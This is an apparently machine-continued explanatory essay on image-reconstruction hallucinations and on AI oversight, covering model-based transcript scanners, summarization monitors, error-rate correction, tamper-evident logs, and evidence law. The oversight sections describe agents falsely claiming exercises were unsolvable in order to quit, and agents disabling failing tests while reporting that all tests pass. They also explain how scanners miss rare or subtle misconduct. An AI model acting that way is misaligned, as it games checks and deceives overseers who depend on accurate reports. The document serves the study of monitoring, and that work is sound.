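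A companion theorem shows that some error is unavoidable. If a method returns one realistic, consistent image for a feasible set of diameter D, then for any size below D/2 there is a patient in that set to whom the method transfers a detail of that size. A method with realistic outputs that barely respond to noise has the same problem, and the team notes that adding noise during training does not protect against it. A method can avoid this by returning a wide enough spread of images, or by giving up realism, as (5,5) does. The transferred details are small only relative to the feasible set, so after a very fast scan they could include a lesion.

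The upper limit is of limited use in a hospital because nobody has a complete collection of realistic brain images. The team's algorithm searches a finite collection for images that fit the same measurements and records the largest distance between them. As the collection grows to cover every kind of image, this distance approaches the true diameter from below. Half the recorded distance is therefore a valid minimum for the worst error of any method, but the full distance is not a safe maximum, since the collection may not include the most extreme pair.

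An experiment with handwritten digits matched the theory's prediction. The team trained a network to sharpen shrunken images of digits, once without noise and once at each of two noise levels. More noise means more digits could have produced the same blurry image. The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images, and the number rose with the noise level.

### Pasting a lesion into the null space

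For scans, Iagaru and colleagues propose a test that a radiologist could apply to one suspicious feature, or to a place where something might be missing:

1. Check that the reconstruction agrees with the measurements and looks realistic.
2. Copy a relevant detail, such as a cyst, from another patient's scan. To test a feature that is already there, copy a patch of ordinary tissue instead.
3. Keep only the null-space part of the change that this detail would make.
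4. Blend it into the reconstruction and look at the result.

The new image fits the measurements about as well as the old one. If it also looks like a real patient with a different finding, the measurements are not enough to tell which image is right. If the detail no longer looks real, the measurements constrain it, and the reader has some reason to trust the original reconstruction there.

A two-pixel example shows what the third step does. A detail that brightens the left pixel by 4 is (4,0), and its null-space part is (2,−2). Adding this to (5,5) gives (7,3), which still sums to 10. The detail is now half as bright, and the pixel next to it is darker by 2. On a real scan, it matters whether a detail altered this way still looks like anatomy.

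The team tried this on brain scans reconstructed with a standard U-Net at 8x acceleration, and on Sentinel-2 satellite images that a diffusion model sharpened from 10-metre to 2.5-metre resolution.

| Image | Change | Result after keeping only the null-space part |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | Blood vessels added or removed | Realistic, and absent from the U-Net's output |
| Brain MRI | Central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) replaced | Realistic, and absent from the output |
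| Brain MRI | Pineal cyst added | Realistic, and absent from the output |
| Brain MRI | Mass added | Strongly altered, because part of the mass would show in the measurements |
| Satellite | Condition of buildings changed | Realistic, so the coarse image cannot settle it |
| Satellite | Houses removed | Only blurred, so a consistent method must draw something there |

The U-Net's failure to show the cyst counts less against the network because the team had removed nearly everything about the cyst that the scanner could register. Any reasonably stable method would have returned almost the same image with or without it. The result shows that a realistic cyst can fit into the null space of an 8x scan. For the mass, the team could not decide whether the altered image still looked real. If it did, a network could miss such a mass too.

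The team also simplified these brain scans by merging the signals from several receiver coils into one before deleting data. A clinical scanner keeps the coils separate and gains information from their different positions, so the null space of a real 8x scan should be smaller.

To compare the theory with actual errors, the team generated 2,000 pairs of brain images that differed only in the central ventricle. They kept 1,686 pairs after discarding any whose measurements differed too much, whose reconstructions were inconsistent, or whose two reconstructions were too far apart. The U-Net's worst error on a pair was rarely as low as the theoretical minimum, which is half the distance between the two images, but it was of the same order of magnitude. Its output usually matched neither ventricle. The distance between the two images did not work as an upper limit on the error, because two images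 poorly represent all the brains that fit the data. Because the team selected pairs that met the theory's conditions, the test does not estimate how often networks get ventricles wrong.

Ideally, software would find the alternatives without a person choosing what to paste, but this failed on the MRI data. Even the pairs with the closest measurements, among more than 16,500 brain slices, differed by more than noise, since the U-Net could still recover different details from each. Brains vary too much for two patients in such a collection to match by chance.

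The team cut 179 pairs of satellite images into more than 160,000 small patches, which made it possible to search for alternatives automatically. For a patch of forest, the search might return farmland, which is unlikely in that place but compatible with the coarse image. The model's errors on this data were close to the theoretical minimum. The team attributes this to the model producing values near the middle of the possibilities instead of sharp detail.

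The pasting test works only when the forward operator is known and linear, and its result depends on how the user measures the difference between two images. Someone must also judge whether an image is realistic, and no automatic method can guarantee this in general. Perhaps most important in practice, the test examines only the details the user thinks to try.

### A detector for virtual stains

A trained detector doesn't need such a list. The best-known example comes from pathology, where laboratories dye thin slices of tissue to make cells visible under a microscope. In virtual staining, a network predicts the dyed image from a photograph of undyed tissue. The network can omit cell nuclei or add nuclei that aren't in the tissue.

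Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a detector called AQuA in *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2025. AQuA passes a virtually stained image to a second network that predicts the photograph of the undyed tissue, stains that prediction again, and repeats the cycle. Small inconsistencies accumulate, and a classifier learns to recognise their pattern. Without seeing the chemically dyed slide, AQuA separated good from bad images with 99.8% accuracy on kidney tissue and 97.8% on lung tissue. It also rejected realistic-looking images that board-certified pathologists had accepted. In one transplant case, a poor staining network left out so many immune cells that a pathologist might have missed signs of organ rejection.

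The accuracy figures are for an easier task than judging whether a particular nucleus is real. Huang and colleagues labelled an image "bad" if it came from a staining network that they had stopped training early, and "good" if it came from a fully trained one. AQuA therefore learned to recognise images from undertrained networks, while a hospital would worry about the occasional false nucleus from a fully trained one. The test tissue came from three kidney patients and one lung patient. The comparison with pathologists is also not quite fair, because they were grading the quality of the stain.

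AQuA recognised failures from networks that had memorised too few examples, a kind of failure it had not trained on. After some retraining on ten good slides, its accuracy was 87.6% on chemically dyed lung slides from dozens of other sites. But it accepted a lung image made up almost entirely of red blood cells, which the pathologists rejected. Such images were rare in its training data, so the detector had the same kind of blind spot as the networks it checks. UCLA's *AI Watching AI* (2025) presents the tool as a possible gatekeeper for clinics, and notes that the university has applied for a patent naming three of the researchers as inventors.

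### Which further measurement would settle it

A detector can raise suspicion that a detail in the null space was invented, and the kernel size can limit how large such a detail could be in principle. Confirming or refuting the suspicion requires new data that differ between the two candidate images.

Repeating the same scan helps only with details that the scanner registered weakly. On the two-pixel machine that also records a thousandth of the difference, noise of about 0.02 can hide whether a patient is (9,1) or (1,9). Averaging 100 readings cuts the noise to about 0.002, which makes the two patients easy to tell apart. A machine that records only the sum can't tell them apart however many times it repeats the scan, so it has to measure one pixel separately.

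In MRI, that means recording some of the k-space lines that the fast scan skipped. A pasted cyst can help to choose which ones, because the images with and without the cyst differ mainly on the skipped lines, and software can calculate where the difference is largest. Burns and Fridovich-Keil list choosing further measurements as one use of sampled reconstructions. The patient must still be in the scanner or come back. Virtual staining makes rechecking easier because it leaves the tissue undyed, so a laboratory can still stain the same slice chemically if a nucleus is in doubt.

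## The view that models must do most of the reading in AI oversight

Stored transcripts, like the undyed tissue in virtual staining, let an overseer go back and check a doubtful detail, but only if someone has time to read them. Supporters of model-assisted review argue that models must do most of the reading because agents produce far more text than people can read.

### More text than people can read

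Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined one test run in which an agent had to do a machine-learning research project and write a paper on it. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and 89% of them came from helper agents that the main agent launched. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read it all. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They point out that reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the transcripts do.

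Most transcripts are shorter, but they are numerous. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, collected transcripts of 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking exercises, many longer than 10,000 words. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a collection of 345,667 agent runs from 21 public benchmarks and analyses a sample of 27,803.

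Models can read on this scale cheaply. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of summarizing and sorting 100,000 conversations at $48.81, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. A person spending three minutes on each conversation would need 5,000 hours. The researchers, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also give two reasons besides cost for having a model do the reading. Users' conversations contain private information, and the work can expose human reviewers to distressing material.

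A model reader doesn't get tired, but it can still label the same text differently on another reading. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label the research activity in each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. It gave the same label all five times for 82% of them. Pilditch and colleagues stress that even perfect agreement would show only that the labels were repeatable, not that they were correct.

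Models sometimes find patterns that people have missed. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a group of model agents that reads transcripts and builds its own categories of behaviour instead of starting from a list. On more than 7,500 runs, its categories covered 74–91% of the failure types in human-written lists and included patterns that those lists lacked.

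### From the log to a human reviewer

Companies commonly screen AI conversations with classifiers, programs that score one exchange at a time. These can miss harm that appears only in bulk. A request to click a button on a website may be part of an ordinary software test, or it may be one of thousands of fake clicks on advertisements. In 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic deals with this problem for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer desktop:

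1. The company logs each exchange, including the text and images that the model received and what it produced.
2. A filter selects the relevant traffic, in this case the use of the desktop feature.
3. A model condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
4. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a summary of the summaries. It cites the exchanges that support its conclusions.
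5. The same step assigns a level of harm, using written definitions and examples, and this determines which cases people review.
6. Staff read the high-level summary. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they open the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, and may then warn or ban the user.

The summary of summaries can reveal a click farm even when no single exchange looks wrong. The instructions also tell the model to flag obvious harm that its definitions do not cover. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the definitions did not explicitly mention.

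Staff checked the summaries of single exchanges against the originals. They rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough, although a summary with minor faults could still pass. The higher-level summaries were harder to check, and the routine Sumers and colleagues describe could detect only some errors. A reviewer who opened the original exchanges would discover that a summary had exaggerated the harm, but had no reason to open them if a summary wrongly made a user look harmless.

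Clio, a separate Anthropic system, looks for patterns across many users. A model writes a short description of each conversation, and software groups conversations with similar descriptions. A model then gives each group a title and arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands. In one group, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules when read alone, but staff investigated the accounts, found they were working together, and removed them.

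Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on about 19,500 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% to the correct one of 20 topics, and 84% in a second set about harmful subjects. The researchers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests. These summaries usually kept the more harmful requests, which would be worse for a safety tool to miss.

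Clio is much less useful for rare events. To protect privacy, its ordinary version discards groups with too few accounts. Safety investigations skip that step, and authorized staff can trace the results to particular users, but the method still relies on similarities between many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues write that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic does not automatically act against accounts based solely on a Clio group.

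OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a more automated system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. The first layer is a set of activation probes, which check a model's internal calculations for warning signs. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow in that order, and people respond at the end. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

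Government evaluators use model readers mainly to check their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses them to find agents that cheated, as it explains in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The UK institute worked with the software developer Meridian Labs on *Inspect Scout*, a free tool that can run scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. A scanner is a program or language model that searches transcripts for a defined pattern.

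### Seven steps for building a scanner

In April 2026, researchers from both government institutes, the independent evaluator METR and several other organizations published a common method for analyzing logs, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026). They illustrate it with a scanner for refusals. They had tested agents ten times on each of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench, and the scores were unexpectedly low.

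| Step | In the refusal example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Find out whether faults in the test had distorted the scores |
| 2. Prepare a database | Collect the transcripts and remove incomplete runs |
| 3. Explore the logs | Read low-scoring runs, where some agents had declined steps as too dangerous |
| 4. Refine the question | Ask whether refusals were lowering the scores |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Have a model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal |
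| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with a person's |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals for each model, or rerun the affected exercises |

The team first tried to find refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but agents refused in too many other ways. They then tried a language model, which sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it until they made its role clearer in the instructions. They also gave the model whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

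The scanner's F1 score for distinguishing refusals from other behaviour was 0.998 out of 1 on 400 samples. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that the scanner catches. The scanner chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. These scores are very high, but refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and one researcher supplied the labels. The guide also names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives scores for Claude Sonnet 4. This matters because Dubois and colleagues themselves advise validating the whole setup again whenever the scanner's model changes.

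During validation, the team found that some agents had given up while claiming that the exercise was unsolvable or the computer environment was faulty. They widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this, then compared the scanner with the human labels again on the same samples. Because those samples had prompted the change, any improvement looks larger than it would on new transcripts. But if a person had not read the results, the scanner would have kept applying a definition that was too narrow.

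For this reason, Dubois and colleagues insist that people read some transcripts by hand, and some of those in full. They suggest choosing runs of different lengths, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where an agent solved a hard task but failed an easy one. Reviewers should also read transcripts that the scanner did not flag, since they can only find what it missed there. The scanner should cite the passages behind each flag to make it easier to check, because scanners sometimes report content that is not in the transcript.

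### What the error rates mean for 10,000 transcripts

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, and the agent misbehaved in 1% of them. A scanner flags 80% of the bad transcripts (a sensitivity of 0.80) and passes 98% of the others (a specificity of 0.98).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

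Most of the flags are false alarms, because acceptable transcripts are so common that a 2% error rate on them produces 198 mistakes. Staff who read all 278 flagged transcripts would still find 80 bad ones, compared with about three if they read 278 at random. This is the best argument for model readers, and it holds even if the scanner is not especially accurate.

The raw count is a poor estimate of how often the agent misbehaves, because 278 flags suggest a rate of 2.78%, nearly three times the true one. If the company knows the scanner's error rates, it can correct the estimate. Write θ for the true rate, p for the flagged share, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. The flags come from bad transcripts that the scanner catches and acceptable ones that it wrongly flags:

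p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

and with the numbers above,

θ = (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 0.01

This is the true rate of 1%. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for models that grade other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and c from examples that people have labelled.

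The estimate's accuracy depends on those labels, and when misconduct is rare, it depends heavily on specificity. The same 278 flags give a rate of 0.36% if the company believes that c is 0.975 instead of 0.98, and 1.63% if it believes that c is 0.985. People would have to label about 3,000 acceptable transcripts to measure a specificity of 0.98 to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence.

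Researchers often have far fewer labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers, which a model had judged similar or not. The researchers used 164 labelled pairs to estimate the model's sensitivity at 0.871 and its specificity at 0.968. At that specificity, false alarms alone would produce a flagged share of 3.2%, so the researchers treat any share below that as zero. By the same rule, a company with this scanner and a flagged share of 2.78% would report no misconduct.

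Low sensitivity is harder to notice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked the work of transaction agents in commercial use and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing. When sensitivity is that low, an overseer can infer very little from an absence of flags about how many defects there are.

Even an exact correction gives only a rate. The company can learn that about 20 bad transcripts remain among the 9,722 that the scanner passed, but not which ones they are. That may be enough for comparing two versions of an agent, but it is not enough if any one of the 20 could involve a serious breach.

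### Putting summaries before the scanner

So far the scanner has read complete transcripts. Now suppose that it reads only the last of three levels of summary. At each level, the fact that shows the misconduct has an independent 90% chance of surviving, and the scanner can catch the case only if the fact reaches it. The chance of detection is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.58

The company now catches about 58 of the 100 bad transcripts instead of 80, although no level of summary looks unreliable when tested separately. The 90% figure is only for illustration, since real summaries differ in what they leave out. Different levels may also drop the same facts. If the first summary drops every fact that the later ones would have dropped, the later ones lose nothing more and the company catches 72.

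The company will not notice the loss if it validates the scanner using labels that people assign from the same final summaries, because those people will also miss any fact that has disappeared. It will measure a sensitivity of 0.80 and calculate a corrected misconduct rate of about 0.7% instead of 1%. The company can avoid this by labelling the original transcripts and testing the summaries and scanner together.

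Some kinds of misconduct are much easier to detect because they are repeated. A click farm leaves traces in hundreds of exchanges, so a summary can omit many of them and still show the pattern. An agent that switches off one failing test may leave a single line, which a summary could omit. Anthropic's summaries are therefore better suited to detecting repeated misconduct than single events. Telling the model what to look for should help with single events too, but if no one has thought of an event, the model has to recognise the harm unprompted.

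Because models are cheap to run, the scanner can also avoid the loss altogether by reading the originals, with summaries used only for people. Transect, the UK institute's tool, largely works this way. To label each output of the main agent, the model reads it in full, along with up to three outputs on either side. The tool places the labels on a timeline, and a reviewer can go from any label to the original text.

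In the research run, the model used as a scanner labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Pilditch and colleagues offer two explanations. The agent may have had few ideas, or the scanner, which had to choose one main label for each output, may have missed brief or secondary thinking. A reviewer can investigate by following the link to the source. The timeline shows less about the helpers, which produced most of the text, because it labels them by their instructions, which they may not have followed.

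### When the validation expires

A common objection is that a scanner's measured error rates apply only to the conditions of the test. Companies release new models, give them new tasks and change their instructions, and any of these changes can alter how misconduct looks in a transcript.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much this can matter. Fiedler had two models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. He scored each grader by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3. The grader and the exam subject were the same, so the difference came from the model being graded. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both graded models,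 one comparison confidently ranked them in the wrong order.

The same mistake could make an agent seem safer than it is. Suppose a new version misbehaves just as often as the old one, in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, but less obviously, so the scanner's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The scanner now flags 40 bad transcripts and 198 acceptable ones. The company, still using the old error rates, calculates

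(0.0238 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78 = 0.0049

and concludes that misconduct has fallen by half. Staff who read every flag would reach the same conclusion, because they would find 40 real cases where they used to find 80.

Supporters of model readers reply that validation should be continuous, with people labeling new samples whenever the agent, the tasks, the scanner or its instructions change, and at regular intervals in between. Fiedler's results support this, but they also imply smaller savings, because a company must label some output from each new model to find out whether it can reuse the old error rates.

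Random samples alone are a slow way to notice the problem. If staff read 300 of the transcripts that the scanner passed, they have about a 54% chance of finding no bad ones when the scanner's sensitivity is 0.80, and still a 16% chance when it has fallen to 0.40. A sample with no bad transcripts is therefore weak evidence that the scanner is working.

Planted cases give a much quicker answer. If the company feeds in 100 transcripts it knows are bad, a fall from 80 flags to 40 is unmistakable. But planted cases come from past incidents or someone's imagination, and the new agent may misbehave in a way nobody has seen. Random samples can reveal such behaviour, so a company needs both. OpenAI, for example, combines recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. Using several different models as scanners can also help, provided they do not share blind spots.

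Dubois and colleagues list the number of transcripts people should read for this validation as an open question. The labels also have to come from complete transcripts, so a company that deletes the transcripts after summarizing them can no longer measure what its summaries and scanners missed.

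## The view that the original record must be kept and read

A company that keeps only summaries cannot recover what the summarizing model left out. If it also keeps the transcripts, it can have a better model summarize them later, search them for a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought of, or have someone read them directly. Supporters of strict record-keeping therefore treat the original record as the evidence, and anything a model writes about it as one interpretation of that evidence.

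Trial lawyers have long worked this way. The US Federal Rules of Evidence normally require an original or a faithful duplicate to prove what a document, recording or photograph contains. They allow a summary when the originals are too bulky to examine in court, but whoever offers it must let the other side inspect the originals. The same arrangement suits cases where a model condenses a record. It helps less with reconstruction, where the original record is incomplete.

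### The prompt in R v Gibson

In September 2026 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales dealt with a case in which the source and the finished text were not enough to explain what had happened. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the appeal of Jerome Gibson, who was serving 44 months for offences including grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. At the sentencing hearing, the prosecution had relied on a statement about how the crimes had affected the victim.

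A police officer had produced the statement by uploading the victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. The officer asked for the "most impactful" statement possible, quoted the sentencing guideline, and told Copilot to make the statement meet the higher category of harm. The officer's stated goals were to get the highest sentence and to make a judge weep.

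The sentencing judge apparently recognized the statement as rhetoric and relied on it only for the facts that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The victim had mentioned both in the interview, so the Court of Appeal was satisfied that Copilot had not invented them. It held that the statement had not increased the sentence and rejected this ground of appeal. But it called the officer's use of AI "deplorable" and said that nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared in this way in a criminal case.

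The interview transcript was enough to check the facts, but it could not have shown why the statement read as it did. A text can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead through what it stresses and omits. Without the prompt, the court might have seen only florid writing. Dolan and Hill point out that police officers are allowed to draft a witness's statement, as long as it contains the witness's own uninfluenced account. In their reading, the court objected to an officer corrupting the evidence, which he or she happened to do with AI.

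### What has to be kept

To check a text that a model helped to write, an overseer needs the original record, the prompt, the model's version, the intermediate drafts, and links from each claim to the passage that supports it. California requires some of this for police reports under *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since January 2026. The state enacted the law as Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB524*, 2025).

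| What to keep | What an overseer can check with it | Whether section 13663 requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | Whether events happened as described | Partly. The agency must note which footage the software used, but the section does not set a period for keeping the footage |
| Model and version | Whether a known fault affected the text | Partly. The report must name the program, but not the version |
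| Prompt and settings | What the user asked for | No |
| Intermediate drafts | What the model wrote and what a person changed | Only the first AI draft |
| Links to source passages | Whether a given claim has support | No |

The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the initial text produced solely by AI, for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also record who used the software. The officer signs the final version to confirm that its facts are correct, and each report carries a notice that AI helped write it.

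Suppose an officer signs a report saying that a man reached for his waistband, but the footage shows him raising his hands. With the first draft, a defence lawyer can find out whether the software wrote that phrase and the officer left it in, or the officer added it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported the bill, gives this as the reason for keeping the draft. EFF also accuses the makers of report-writing software of deliberately obscuring which parts the AI wrote. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the state's public defenders' association warned that police narratives too often become "the default truth", even when they contain errors.

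An earlier version of the bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required agencies to keep every draft. Under the enacted version, an officer could ask the software to rewrite a paragraph in stronger terms, and the agency would not have to keep the rewritten draft. The law would probably not have covered the Gibson statement, because it applies to official reports and to software that drafts them from camera footage or an officer's dictation, not to an interview transcript pasted into a chatbot.

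The version matters because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. But even an overseer who has the version and the prompt may be unable to reproduce the output, since language models usually generate text partly at random. The agency therefore has to keep the output as well.

Linking each claim in a summary to its source passage saves the most reading time. If a one-page summary makes 20 claims about a 900-page transcript, a reviewer with links can check all 20 in well under an hour. The links work well for catching false claims but not omissions, because if the summary never mentions a disabled test, it has no link to the passage that shows it.

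### Proving that nobody changed the log

A stored record is useful only if the overseer can trust that nobody has edited it. Engineers therefore make the log append-only, so the software can add entries but not alter or delete them. Administrators can often get around this restriction, so engineers also add a hash chain to detect changes.

A hash function turns any text into a short code. In a chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry and on the code before it:

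code of entry n = H(code of entry n − 1, entry n)

where H is the hash function. As a toy example, let the entries be the numbers 12, 5 and 30, and let H multiply the previous code by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Starting from 0, the codes are 12, 89 and 53. If someone later changes the 5 to a 6, the codes become 12, 90 and 60, and the final code no longer matches.

The toy function is easy to cheat, since changing the 30 to 23 as well brings the final code back to 53. Real hash functions make it impractical to find a second change that offsets the first. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and its designers intended that nobody could find two texts with the same code.

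An administrator who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every code after it. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest code to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. If the auditor received 53 on Monday, they can detect the change if the company produces a log on Friday in which Monday's code is 60. The administrator can still change entries written after the last code was sent, so sending a code every hour protects the log better than sending one every month.

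This proves that the log has not changed since the auditor received the code, but not that the entries are true or that the log is complete. If an agent switches off a failing test and then writes that all tests pass, the chain preserves the false statement. A company that records only every tenth tool call can still build an unbroken chain from those calls.

A log written by the agent is a self-report, even if it is sealed against later changes. It is better for the software that carries out the tool calls to record each one before running it. An overseer can check for missing entries by comparing the log with records from systems the agent contacted, such as a web server's list of the requests it received.

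### What courts and legislators have done

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case about a shooting outside a bar near Seattle, a Washington State trial court refused to accept a model's output in place of the original video. The defence wanted to show the jury a phone video that its expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. The sharpened version had about 16 times as many pixels as the blurry original. The judge excluded it because forensic video analysts had not generally accepted the method as reliable, and because the software used opaque methods to determine what to show.

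As with a fast scan, the extra detail had to come from the software's prior. The defence could still use the original video, so it lost only some apparent clarity. The judge would have faced a much harder choice if the sharpened version were the only one that had survived. The ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts.

US federal rulemakers have moved more slowly. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains the gap that they want to close. An expert who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable, but a party might avoid that test by presenting the output through someone who merely pressed the button. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test in both situations. The party offering the output would have to show that it

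- helps the judge or jury,
- rests on sufficient facts or data,
- comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

A redraft from May 2026 would also require notice to the other side and, in all but exceptional circumstances, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. The draft does not explicitly require parties to keep prompts or inputs, but an expert would struggle to give that explanation without them, so parties would have a strong reason to keep them.

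Some public commenters on proposed Rule 707 saw no problem yet to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The advisory committee did not recommend action in May. Its parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of December 2026, the rule is still a draft.

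The same committee is considering a Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes. Brinsa (2026) describes the working draft, which the committee has not approved, in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. A party who alleges that AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

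The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed eight kinds of evidence that could support the allegation. One is the absence of the original file when a party offers only a version derived from it. Another is a gap in the chain of custody, the record of who held the file and when. Brinsa counts at most two that concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The rest concern the file's history and other outside evidence.

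It is unclear how often courts need such a rule. In a survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents said a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, but the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. In one Texas case that Brinsa recounts, fabricated audiovisual material from an informant led to an indictment, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed it. As of early November, Ontario was drafting civil rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected that month (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

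The European Union has gone furthest in creating a general duty to keep logs, although the duty does not yet apply. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organizations that use their systems must keep the logs for at least six months, under the provisions in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

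These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review describes an amendment that took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains the logging articles.

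Article 12 also requires logs only of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, not complete transcripts. For remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face, the minimum log includes input data only for searches that led to a match. If the system wrongly fails to match someone, the Act's minimum doesn't require anyone to keep the image that would reveal the mistake. *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), by FireTail, a company that sells AI security tools, adds that Article 12 contains nothing about protecting logs from tampering, and recommends securing them independently of the system that wrote them.

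### How many transcripts to read

An archive that nobody opens can help after an incident, but it will not reveal one. The simplest way to use it is to read a random sample. If a fault occurs in a share θ of all transcripts, the chance that n random ones are all free of it is

(1 − θ)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of meeting the fault at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − θ)

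With θ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the overseer has to read 299 transcripts. This assumes that the overseer recognizes the fault every time it appears.

| Share of transcripts with the fault | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 299 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

The size of the archive hardly affects how many transcripts people need to read, as long as the archive is much larger than the sample. A company with 10 million transcripts needs to read no more than a company with 50,000 to get the same assurance about a fault that appears in 1% of them. People can therefore keep up a random audit even when the number of transcripts grows much faster than the staff.

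If all 299 transcripts are clean, the overseer can rule out a fault rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but an archive of 10,000 could still contain dozens of faults. If only one of the 10,000 transcripts records a catastrophe, a random sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it. The overseer would have to read 9,500 transcripts to raise that chance to 95%.

Overseers therefore need to target their reading to find rare faults. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 transcripts contain a serious fault, and that eight of those are among the 500 in which the agent deleted files or changed its own permissions. A random sample of 299 from the whole archive has about a 26% chance of including any of the 10. A random sample of 299 from those 500 would almost certainly include at least one of the eight, and about five on average.

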